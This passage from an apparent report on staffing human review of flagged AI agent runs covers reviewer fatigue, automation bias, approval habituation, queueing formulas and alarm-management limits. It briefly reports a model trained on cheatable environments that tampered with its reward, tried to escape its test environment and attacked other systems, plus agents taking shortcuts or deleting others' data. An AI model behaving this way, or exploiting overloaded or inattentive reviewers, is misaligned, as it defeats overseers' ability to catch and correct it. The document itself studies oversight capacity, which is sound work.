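Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week, a manageable number next to 13,800 alerts a day, because automated stages have already discarded nearly everything the monitors flagged. In a SOC, overload often shows up as a queue of unread alerts. A laboratory that filters this heavily can have the same overload without a queue, and then the harm comes from what the filter discards. The trade-off in the simulation, far fewer reviews but far fewer contained attacks, is therefore more relevant to laboratories than the raw number of alerts.

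Laboratory reviewers have more evidence than SOC analysts, who see an attacker's traces and have to infer the rest. At the supercomputing centre, investigations after an attack took 53 days on average, and 22% of reports never established how the attacker had got in. A laboratory's reviewer can read the agent's task, its written reasoning and each of its actions, and can ask the employee who started the run what they wanted. Reviewers should therefore be able to dismiss benign triggers much more quickly. However, written reasoning does not always reflect what drove an action, and none of this helps if nobody recorded the run.

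A laboratory can also stop alarms at their source. Attackers tried to break into the supercomputing centre from more than 720,000 addresses, and the SOC could only block them as they appeared. A laboratory whose agents raise too many flags can pause the agents until reviewers catch up, then correct the instruction, permission or tool that caused the flags. A SOC usually can't correct the cause when a client insists on keeping an old version of Java. The laboratory's correction has to change what the agents do, because if it only stops them from setting off the monitor, reviewers have less work but the risk remains.

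The most successful SOC methods are difficult to copy because serious harm is rare. The system at Sophos learned from six months of data in which analysts had judged about 162,000 alerts worth investigating. At 50 transcripts a week, Anthropic's researchers would read 1,300 in that time, and many would be harmless. A laboratory can create test cases to supplement these transcripts, but they may not resemble the harm that eventually occurs.

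Laboratories are also less sure than security teams what to look for. Security teams share a public catalogue of attack techniques, and the SigmaHQ rules cover 329 of them. Monitors of AI agents have to recognise broader problems, such as deception or a serious departure from what the user wanted, and these judgements depend heavily on context. For example, an agent that deletes 500 jobs may be following instructions or destroying a colleague's work. SOC analysts often couldn't justify their verdicts even on familiar kinds of alarm, so laboratory reviewers will probably disagree more often.

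The agents in a laboratory may also be copies of one model. SOCs face something similar with botnets, networks of hijacked machines that all run the same software, but most botnet alerts concern crude scans that are easy to block. A laboratory can't simply block all its copies, because they do its legitimate work. However, one change to the shared model may fix them all.

It also makes past decisions a less reliable guide. Suppose reviewers dismiss the same flag 200 times because agents were copying files for a harmless reason. A triage system that learns from those decisions would close the next such flag too, even if that agent was copying files it should not have accessed. When the laboratory releases a new model internally, thousands of agents can change their behaviour on the same day, while the triage system still relies on decisions reviewers made about the old model.

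## How reviewers' accuracy changes with workload

A reviewer who closes 60 cases a day instead of 20 may not find three times as many harmful runs. Psychologists have identified four effects that can make people miss more: attention declines during a long watch, people overlook things that rarely occur, they rely too much on automated advice, and they get used to approving repeated requests. These effects often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, rest helps a tired reviewer, but harmful runs are still rare and therefore easy to overlook.

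### Long watches

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long people can keep looking for faint, occasional signals, as radar operators had to in the Second World War. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, once a second. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened 12 times in each half hour of a two-hour watch. People missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

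Someone who watches an agent's run live and waits for a mistake is in roughly the same position as Mackworth's participants. A reviewer who investigates flagged cases has more to do, because each case requires finding evidence and making a decision, so the vigilance decrement is probably a bigger problem for live supervision than for case review. It also sets in early, since nearly all of the decline in Mackworth's experiment came within the first hour.

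### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and become more reluctant to report a target. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

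Some of these misses may come from pressing the wrong key. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the effect of target rarity largely disappeared. Reviewers of agent runs spend minutes on a case and can usually reopen it, so they may make fewer of these mistakes. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct their answers.

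If the effect carries over to transcripts, filtering flags makes reviewers more accurate as well as less busy. In the earlier example of a million runs, the first monitor raised 10,089 flags, of which 90 (just under 1%) were real. The second stage left about 572, of which 72 (about 13%) were real. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the harmful runs among the unfiltered flags and 16% among the filtered ones, as in Wolfe's experiment. They would find about 63 harmful runs by reviewing every flag and about 60 by reviewing only the filtered ones. Their higher accuracy would make up for most of the 18 harmful runs the second stage discards, and they would do over 9,500 fewer reviews. This is only an illustration, because the miss rates come from searching pictures.

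A particular kind of harm can still be very rare among the cases left after filtering. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches in a mobile baggage-screening game and found that the rarer an item was, the more likely players were to miss it when it appeared. Similarly, a reviewer whose real cases are nearly all accidents may mistake a rare act of sabotage for another accident.

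### Trust in automated advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it against other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task that required responding to events shown on gauges. Half of the students also had an automated aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, but the aid was sometimes wrong. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

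A supervisor can wrongly assume that a run is fine because the monitor didn't flag it, and a reviewer can wrongly accept a summary that calls a flagged run harmless. A heavy workload makes both mistakes more likely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

Reviewers can also trust a monitor too little. After hundreds of false alarms, they may dismiss a real alarm, as Target's security staff may have done in 2013. Reviewers can therefore let harmful runs pass by too readily accepting a monitor's finding that a run is harmless or by too readily dismissing its alarms.

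### Repeated approval requests

Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so users can fall into the habit of approving them. To find out how many dangerous commands people would catch, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

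The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Professionals who are responsible for the result would probably refuse permission more often. But the drop from 17% to 5% occurred within the same test environment, which makes it harder to attribute to low stakes alone. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check.

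In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Someone who read every request attentively would also approve nearly all of them, so this figure doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans may contain more to object to, but people probably also think harder about a few large decisions than about a long series of small ones. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the small decisions altogether by starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

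Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. The figures show that experienced users still steer their agents, but not how many dangerous actions they catch.

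Developers who review code carefully may still approve their agents' actions without checking them closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so a code review would not reveal it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but knowing about the danger was not enough to make developers check.

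### Confident reviewers who missed defects

People can also miss mistakes in an agent's work even when they check it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two it made a mistake that failed the automatic checks. In the other two it introduced a *silent defect*, a mistake the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

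Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a laboratory can't rely on reviewers to identify which of their verdicts need rechecking.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but in 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal this defect, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Across all the tasks, participants produced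 evidence that exposed the defect 35 times, but in five of those cases they did not recognise what it meant.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This suggests that reviewers who have to hurry will miss more, but the difference overstates the value of extra time because fixing a defect also takes time. Skill seems to matter too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

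Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Only six people faced that second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just found a harmful run will read the next case more carefully than the one after it.

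The study used small tasks and mostly intermediate programmers, so a laboratory's reviewers might do better. On the other hand, four of every six tasks began with faulty code, far more than a reviewer would normally see. The participants had only six tasks and were not overloaded, yet they missed most of the silent defects, so a lighter workload would not by itself make reviewers reliable.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

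If reviewers become less accurate as they handle more cases, sending them every doubtful action could let more harm through than sending them only some. Turan built a simulation to explore this, in which the risk-scoring monitor described earlier sends some actions to a reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a capacity of C reviews and then gets worse:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

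Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. Each review beyond the reviewer's capacity, C, lowers this chance by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. The monitor may allow one without review, or it may send one to a reviewer who is too tired to notice. Lowering the monitor's threshold reduces the monitor's misses but gives the reviewer more to read, which increases the reviewer's misses. Turan tried many thresholds and found that the total was lowest at a middling rate:

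| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation had 125 actions. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who receives all of them judges about the last 60 at the minimum accuracy. At the best rate, the reviewer receives 80 and judges only about the last 15 at the minimum accuracy. Choosing the best rate cuts the danger let through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the reviewer's capacity cuts it further, to 22%, so capacity matters more than the choice of threshold in this model.

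No human reviewer took part in the fatigue experiment. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the advantage of a moderate rate follows directly from that assumption, so a laboratory can't use the percentages to decide how many flags to send. Turan also labelled the 125 actions alone, and the only other raters were AI personas.

The result also depends on the order of review. In the simulation, the reviewer takes actions as they arrive, so harmless requests can use up attention before a dangerous one appears. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones at the end would not harm the earlier verdicts, and even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous actions among those added, so it would be best to send every action for review. A laboratory can sort its queue this way when it reviews runs offline, but it has less freedom to do so when each action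 is held until someone approves it, because the agent is waiting.

### Heavier workloads in practice

The best field evidence on heavier review loads comes from a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of pull requests per active developer had slightly more than doubled.

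The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

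Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, or leave a trivial comment. But if they are a rough sign of attention, these reviewers seem to have kept up a fixed amount of close review and approved more of the other pull requests without it, rather than becoming worse at everything, as Turan's model would predict. How much this matters depends on whether they chose the right pull requests to examine closely.

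*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar change across 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests without AI assistance, the rate fell to 46% of the early 2024 level, although people still formally reviewed about 80% of them. Counting completed reviews would therefore have missed most of the change.

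Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change. Developers also didn't seem to fix bugs unusually often after merging AI-written code. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the company's use of automated review also rose, from 19% of pull requests to about 84% by the end. Automated reviewers may have caught mistakes that people would otherwise have caught, and the coding models improved over the same period.

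Counting reverts also misses many kinds of harm, because developers revert a change only if they notice a problem. He and colleagues caution that the measure can overlook defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. It can also miss security weaknesses, since a change that exposes customers' data may work normally until someone exploits it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed real sessions with coding agents, found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of code written only by people. An automatic scanner detected these weaknesses, and people may use agents for different kinds of projects, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of weaker review.

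Very rare harm wouldn't visibly change the revert rate, even if developers noticed all of it. If reviewers had let through one extra catastrophic change in every 10,000, and developers had reverted every one, that would have added only about 20 reverts across the entire dataset.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. As described earlier, the company's reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flagged training environments as false positives. These environments reward a model for completing tasks, so a flawed one can teach it to cheat. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. Reviewers might consider each of these flaws minor, but in simulations the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward.

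Anthropic hasn't said how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, so we can't calculate an error rate. The backlog that led to the April freeze may have contributed to the wrong dismissals, but the company doesn't say that overwork caused them. Reviewers may have been tired, learned to distrust the monitor, or lacked the expertise to recognise the flaw. Anthropic's tighter criteria would help prevent careless dismissals, but each case would take longer to review.

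### Breaks, second readers and better evidence

There is good experimental evidence that breaks counter the vigilance decrement. When Mackworth's participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they kept detecting signals at about their initial rate. Rotation can provide the same relief while keeping the post staffed. European airport rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognise fatigue, but did not test either measure. Rotating reviewers between cases is easier than rotating them during one, because a replacement who takes over partway through has to work out what the agent was doing.

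Rest can only restore a reviewer's starting accuracy. Turan's model assumes that fresh reviewers are perfect, so five reviewers with a capacity of 25 actions each could split the 125 actions and catch every dangerous one. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If rotation had kept them at that level throughout, they would still have approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

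A second reader helps only when the two readers miss different things. If each had an independent 39% chance of finding a defect, together they would find 63% of defects. But some defects are hard for everybody. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. At those rates, two readers would be expected to find about 94% and 15%, so a second reader would add little on the hardest task, where help was most needed.

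Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors if the two work together. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people who did a simulated flight task alone with crews of two. The crews were just as likely to overlook events that the automated aid did not mention and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to overlook unmentioned events. It is probably better for two reviewers to reach their verdicts separately, without seeing the monitor's conclusion first, and then compare them.

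A person can also add little to an automated check. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its study, or 89%, and the testers refused only six of those it allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. People's time would be better spent on plans and unusual cases, where they seem to pay more attention, than on clear-cut commands like these.

Feedback may improve reviewers' judgement. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the other three. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before the feedback and 51% after it. Their checks became more relevant to the task, although they were no more likely to do an extra check. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Mackworth also found that people's performance no longer declined over a watch when they learned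 immediately whether they had caught each signal. A laboratory can give this kind of feedback only on cases whose answers it knows, which is one reason to plant known cases among the real ones.

Better evidence can make a decision easier as well as quicker. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a system that runs a coding agent's command in an isolated copy of the environment and reports what changed. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. In one example, a user asked for a database migration, and the command for it also deleted three tables. The command looked like what the user wanted, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver in these tests was an AI model, so it is not yet known how much such reports help people.

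This kind of report is most useful when a command does visible damage. It would not have revealed the fruit-fly shortcut, because that agent's output looked normal. To catch the shortcut, a reviewer would have needed to see how many flies went into each average.

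## Calculating how many reviewers are needed

The number of reviewers a laboratory needs depends mainly on how many cases arrive each hour and how long each one takes to review. A century ago, telephone companies developed formulas to calculate how many lines and operators would keep callers from waiting too long, and these formulas also work for reviewers.

### From running agents to cases per hour

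The number of cases that arrive each hour, written λ (lambda), is:

λ = agents running at once × cases per agent-hour

If λ (lambda) cases arrive per hour and one reviewer closes μ (mu) cases per hour, the *load* is λ/μ, the average number of reviewers the cases keep busy. *Utilisation* is the load divided by the number of reviewers, which is the share of their time spent on cases. If the load exceeds the number of reviewers, the backlog grows for as long as the agents keep running.

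This example uses Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems, which involved about 950 agents over 21 hours. All inputs below other than those two numbers are assumptions.

First, suppose reviewers skim everything, spending 5 minutes on each agent-hour. The agents produce 950 agent-hours of work every hour, which takes 4,750 minutes to skim, so about 79 reviewers have to be reading at any moment.

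Now suppose people review only cases, and 1% of agent-hours produce one. Then 9.5 cases arrive per hour, or about 200 during the search. If each takes 30 minutes, a reviewer closes two per hour and the load is 9.5/2 = 4.75, so the laboratory needs at least five reviewers at a time. Monitoring cuts the number of people from 79 to five, but nobody looks at the other 99% of agent-hours.

The same assumptions give a load of 150 for the roughly 30,000 agents Anthropic had running in August. If 0.1% of agent-hours produced a case, the load would be 15. The company's researchers actually read about 50 transcripts a week, which at 30 minutes each is less than one full-time job.

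### How long cases wait

Five reviewers have enough capacity for an average load of 4.75, but cases don't arrive evenly. Reviewers who are idle in a quiet hour can't save that time for a busy one, so a queue forms.

*Little's law*, named after the operations researcher John Little, connects the length of the queue to the wait:

average number of cases waiting = λ × average wait

By Little's law, if 10 cases arrive per hour and 60 are usually waiting, the average wait is six hours. The law holds however irregularly cases arrive, as long as the backlog isn't growing indefinitely. A laboratory can therefore estimate its delay from its arrival rate and backlog size, which it probably already records.

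To predict the wait before hiring anyone, a laboratory can use the *Erlang C formula*, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most are short and a few are long, and that all reviewers take cases from one queue. With load a and N reviewers, it first gives the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy:

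A = aᴺ/N! × N/(N − a)

chance of waiting = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + A)

Here N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The average wait is then:

average wait = chance of waiting / (Nμ − λ)

The denominator is the team's spare capacity, or how many more cases per hour it could close than it receives. For five reviewers and a load of 4.75, A is 403 and the other terms add up to 56, so the chance that a case has to wait is 403/459, or 88%. The team can close 10 cases per hour and receives 9.5, so its spare capacity is 0.5 cases per hour. The average wait is 0.88/0.5, or about 1.75 hours.

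With seven reviewers, the chance of waiting falls to 27% and the spare capacity rises to 4.5 cases per hour, so the average wait is under four minutes. The table also gives results for rarer and longer cases:

| Agent-hours that produce a case | Time per case | Load | Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 minutes | 4.75 | 5 | 95% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 1% | 30 minutes | 4.75 | 6 | 79% | 12 minutes |
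| 1% | 30 minutes | 4.75 | 7 | 68% | 4 minutes |
| 1% | 2 hours | 19 | 20 | 95% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 1% | 2 hours | 19 | 24 | 79% | 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 30 minutes | 0.475 | 1 | 48% | 27 minutes |
| 0.1% | 30 minutes | 0.475 | 2 | 24% | 2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2 hours | 1.9 | 2 | 95% | 18 hours 31 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2 hours | 1.9 | 4 | 48% | 9 minutes |

These are long-run averages for a laboratory that runs this many agents continuously. A single 21-hour search that began with no backlog would have a shorter average wait at 95% utilisation, because it would finish before the longest queues had built up.

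The wait matters most when monitoring is offline, because a flagged agent can keep working while its case is in the queue. By Little's law, an average of 17 cases are waiting when there are five reviewers (9.5 × 1.76). If each case concerns a different agent and none of them stops, an average of 17 flagged agents are working while they wait for review.

Small teams need proportionally more slack. At 95% utilisation, the average wait is an hour and a half for a team of 20 and more than 18 hours for a team of two. This is a reason not to divide reviewers into many specialist groups. If the seven reviewers in the example split into groups of three and four, and each group took half the cases, the average wait would rise from 4 minutes to 18.

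A laboratory can shorten the wait for urgent cases without hiring anyone by having reviewers take those cases first. With five reviewers, if triage correctly identified the most urgent fifth of cases, those would wait about 6 minutes and the rest would wait 2 hours 10 minutes. But a serious case that triage had ranked as routine would also wait 2 hours 10 minutes.

### Why real queues are longer

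The Erlang C formula is too optimistic for agent runs, partly because cases can arrive in bursts. Suppose 50 extra cases with different causes arrive within a few minutes, perhaps after the laboratory changes the model its agents share. Seven reviewers, with a spare capacity of 4.5 cases per hour, would take about 11 hours to clear them. Five reviewers would take 100 hours. If all 50 cases have the same cause, grouping can reduce them to a single case, but only after somebody recognises the cause.

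Alarms in industrial control rooms can arrive in extreme bursts. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there normally received 300 to 400 alarms a day, but they received 8,500 during one incident, or about 12 a minute. Investigators found that the operators routinely ignored alarms. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, badly performing alarm systems commonly have peaks of more than 250 alarms in ten minutes.

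Hard cases also lengthen the queue, even if the average time per case stays the same. Suppose nine cases in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes three and a half hours. The average is still 30 minutes, but a few hard cases can occupy most of the team at once. A common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + v²)/2, where v is the standard deviation of the case times divided by their average. In this example v is 2, so waits are two and a half times as long, rising from 4 minutes to 9 with seven reviewers and from 1 hour 45 minutes to about 4 hours 20 minutes with five.

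The formula also assumes a fixed time per case, but reviewers can shorten it by being less careful. If the five reviewers cut their time per case from 30 minutes to 20, the average wait falls from an hour and three-quarters to about 3 minutes, slightly less than with seven careful reviewers. But the hurried reviewers may well be letting more harmful runs through, which a manager who watches only the queue would not notice. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, people who missed a silent defect had spent about half as long on the task as those who fixed it.

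There is some evidence that pace by itself affects accuracy. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* describes an experiment in which people picked out target alarms from a stream of information that arrived every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. Between 2% and 10% of the alarms were targets. The pace affected how well people detected targets, but the share of targets did not. The experiment on the low-prevalence effect varied that share much more widely, from 1% to 50%, so the two results don't contradict each other. Reviewers of agent runs work far more slowly than one item every few seconds, so Stanton's result supports only the general point that hurrying makes people less accurate.

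### Staffing nights and weekends

Agents can run all night, and a week has 168 hours. Keeping one seat filled at all times therefore takes 168/40 = 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before leave and training. If each person is away for 45 of 260 working days a year, the number rises to about 5.1. The seven seats in the example would then need about 36 employees.

A laboratory that can tolerate delay could have reviewers work only during the day. At 9.5 cases per hour, 228 cases arrive each day, and reviewing them takes 114 hours of work. Fifteen people on an eight-hour shift could barely keep up, and each morning they would find about 152 cases from the previous 16 hours. An agent that began deleting data in the early evening could continue all night.

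Engineers could also be on call, free to sleep or do other things until a serious case arrives. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, work this way. Google's *Being On-Call* caps their time on call at a quarter and reserves at least half of their time for engineering projects. If two people are on call at any time and shifts last a week, a team at one site needs at least eight engineers so that each is on call one week in four. Google prefers to split larger teams between two sites in different time zones, with at least six engineers at each, because night shifts harm people's health.

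Eight engineers can cover two roles around the clock only because they don't have to work the whole time they are on call. Google expects them to respond within about 5 minutes for the most urgent services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones, so they don't need to stay at a desk. Eight engineers would not be enough if a case arrived every hour, which would happen in the enzyme example even if only 0.1% of agent-hours produced a case.

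Laboratories also can't add reviewers nearly as quickly as they can double their agents. Google's *On-Call* says that most of the company's reliability teams expect new employees to take three to nine months to become ready for on-call work. In one new team, recruits studied about two dozen topics, practised on past incidents and shadowed experienced colleagues before taking shifts. Reviewers of agent runs would need similar preparation if they had to understand a laboratory's computing clusters and training code.

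Having too many reviewers can leave most of them with little practice. Google warns that engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the systems and may become overconfident or underconfident, so it wants each of them on call at least once or twice a quarter. A laboratory that hired enough reviewers for its worst day could have the same problem.

### Workload limits in other fields

Queueing formulas predict delay, but not how much work a person can do well. Other fields have set workload limits, though the evidence for them is weaker than their wide use suggests.

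Industrial control rooms have guidance on how many alarms an operator should receive. The main sources are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), an engineering association's guide usually known as EEMUA 191, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their figures. An operator console should average about one alarm every ten minutes. An average of two in that time is below standard, and more than two is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a *flood*, which an operator can't manage effectively.

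The Safety Centre explains the target by saying an operator takes ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. If the operator were busy for all ten minutes, one alarm every ten minutes would mean 100% utilisation, and a queue would form. Presumably the operator spends part of that time waiting for a temperature or pressure to change, and can do something else meanwhile.

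These targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, according to *Alarm management by numbers*, an article by the control-system maker Emerson. Experiments have since tested higher rates. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) had 39 volunteers handle alarms on a simulated pipeline. Their performance dropped severely when the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms in ten minutes. A 2015 journal article on this kind of experiment recommends a limit of one alarm per minute, ten times the target in the guidance.

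Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports a follow-up study in which refinery operators and pipeline controllers handled alarms for an hour at each of several rates. They spent 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate (15 alarms in ten minutes) and almost 26 seconds at the highest (30 in ten minutes). At 26 seconds each, 30 alarms take 13 minutes, so a queue formed. The participants dealt with the important alarms about as quickly as before and let the minor ones wait. The article concludes that the guidance is conservative. But the participants had no other duties, and they spent less than half a minute on each alarm, whereas the guidance allows ten minutes for each, so the study doesn't show that a control room could safely send its operators ten times as many alarms.

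Google's limit for on-call engineers is much lower, at two incidents per 12-hour shift. An engineer needs six hours on average to find an incident's cause, repair the damage, write a report and fix the underlying bugs, so two incidents fill the shift. Google wants most days to have no incidents.

Google also describes a hypothetical team that has a limit of two incidents per shift but regularly receives five. At six hours each, that is 30 hours of work. The engineers stop the immediate damage but have no time to find and fix the causes, so the incidents continue, and some engineers leave for quieter teams. An overloaded review team at a laboratory could enter the same cycle, because a reviewer who has time to stop an agent but not to correct its faulty instruction will see the same flag when the next agent receives that instruction.

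The two limits lead to very different staffing numbers for the enzyme search. If a reviewer could take six cases per hour, as in the alarm guidance, two people at a time would be enough. At Google's six hours per incident, the work would occupy an average of 57 people at a time. Nearly all of this difference comes from how much work counts as handling a case. A laboratory should therefore decide what its reviewers must do before they close a case, measure how long that takes, and then set a limit.

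If the laboratory adopted Google's limit for urgent cases and had one person on call, the 950 agents could produce at most one urgent case per 5,700 agent-hours. If the number of agents doubled, the maximum rate per agent-hour would halve.

In 1997, Britain's safety regulator, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, advised limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also said that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. For a laboratory, this would mean that irreversible actions need a block or a permission limit that works even when every reviewer is busy.

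### Why similar agents can need different amounts of review

The number of cases also depends on how well a laboratory can tell which of an agent's results need checking. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much this matters for ordinary errors. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system had to state how confident it was in its answer. The researchers then calculated what would happen if answers below a certain confidence went to a human reviewer and the rest went through unchecked:

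reliability = share unchecked × accuracy of unchecked answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

They used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold for each system, and the other half to test it. They wanted to be statistically confident that at least 76% of final answers were correct, with as little human review as possible.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach the target accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Based on the published figures, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's, even though people reviewed fewer of Sonnet 5's answers.

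For 1,000 questions a day at 30 minutes per review, this difference comes to 48 hours of work a day, or six full-time reviewers. A laboratory that compared the two systems only by accuracy would miss the difference in staffing.

The size of the gap is partly due to chance. Systems tend to report only a few confidence levels, so a laboratory often can't set a threshold exactly where it wants. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate on the questions used to set the thresholds, and Qwen's confidence better predicted which answers were correct. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with only 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

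No human reviewers took part. The researchers assumed reviewers would correctly resolve 90% of the answers they received, so no amount of review could have raised reliability above 90%. GPT-5.4 would still have met the target if reviewers were right 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right 67.7%. If reviewers become less accurate as they get busier, a system that sends them more cases can fail its target even though the agent hasn't changed.

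A laboratory looking for rare harmful runs can't use this method without changes. About a quarter of the answers in the study were wrong, so reviewers would have found mistakes often. An agent's confidence that it has completed a task is also weak evidence that it had permission to do what it did. For example, an agent that deleted a colleague's files to free disk space can be fully and correctly confident that it freed the space.

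### Who should review

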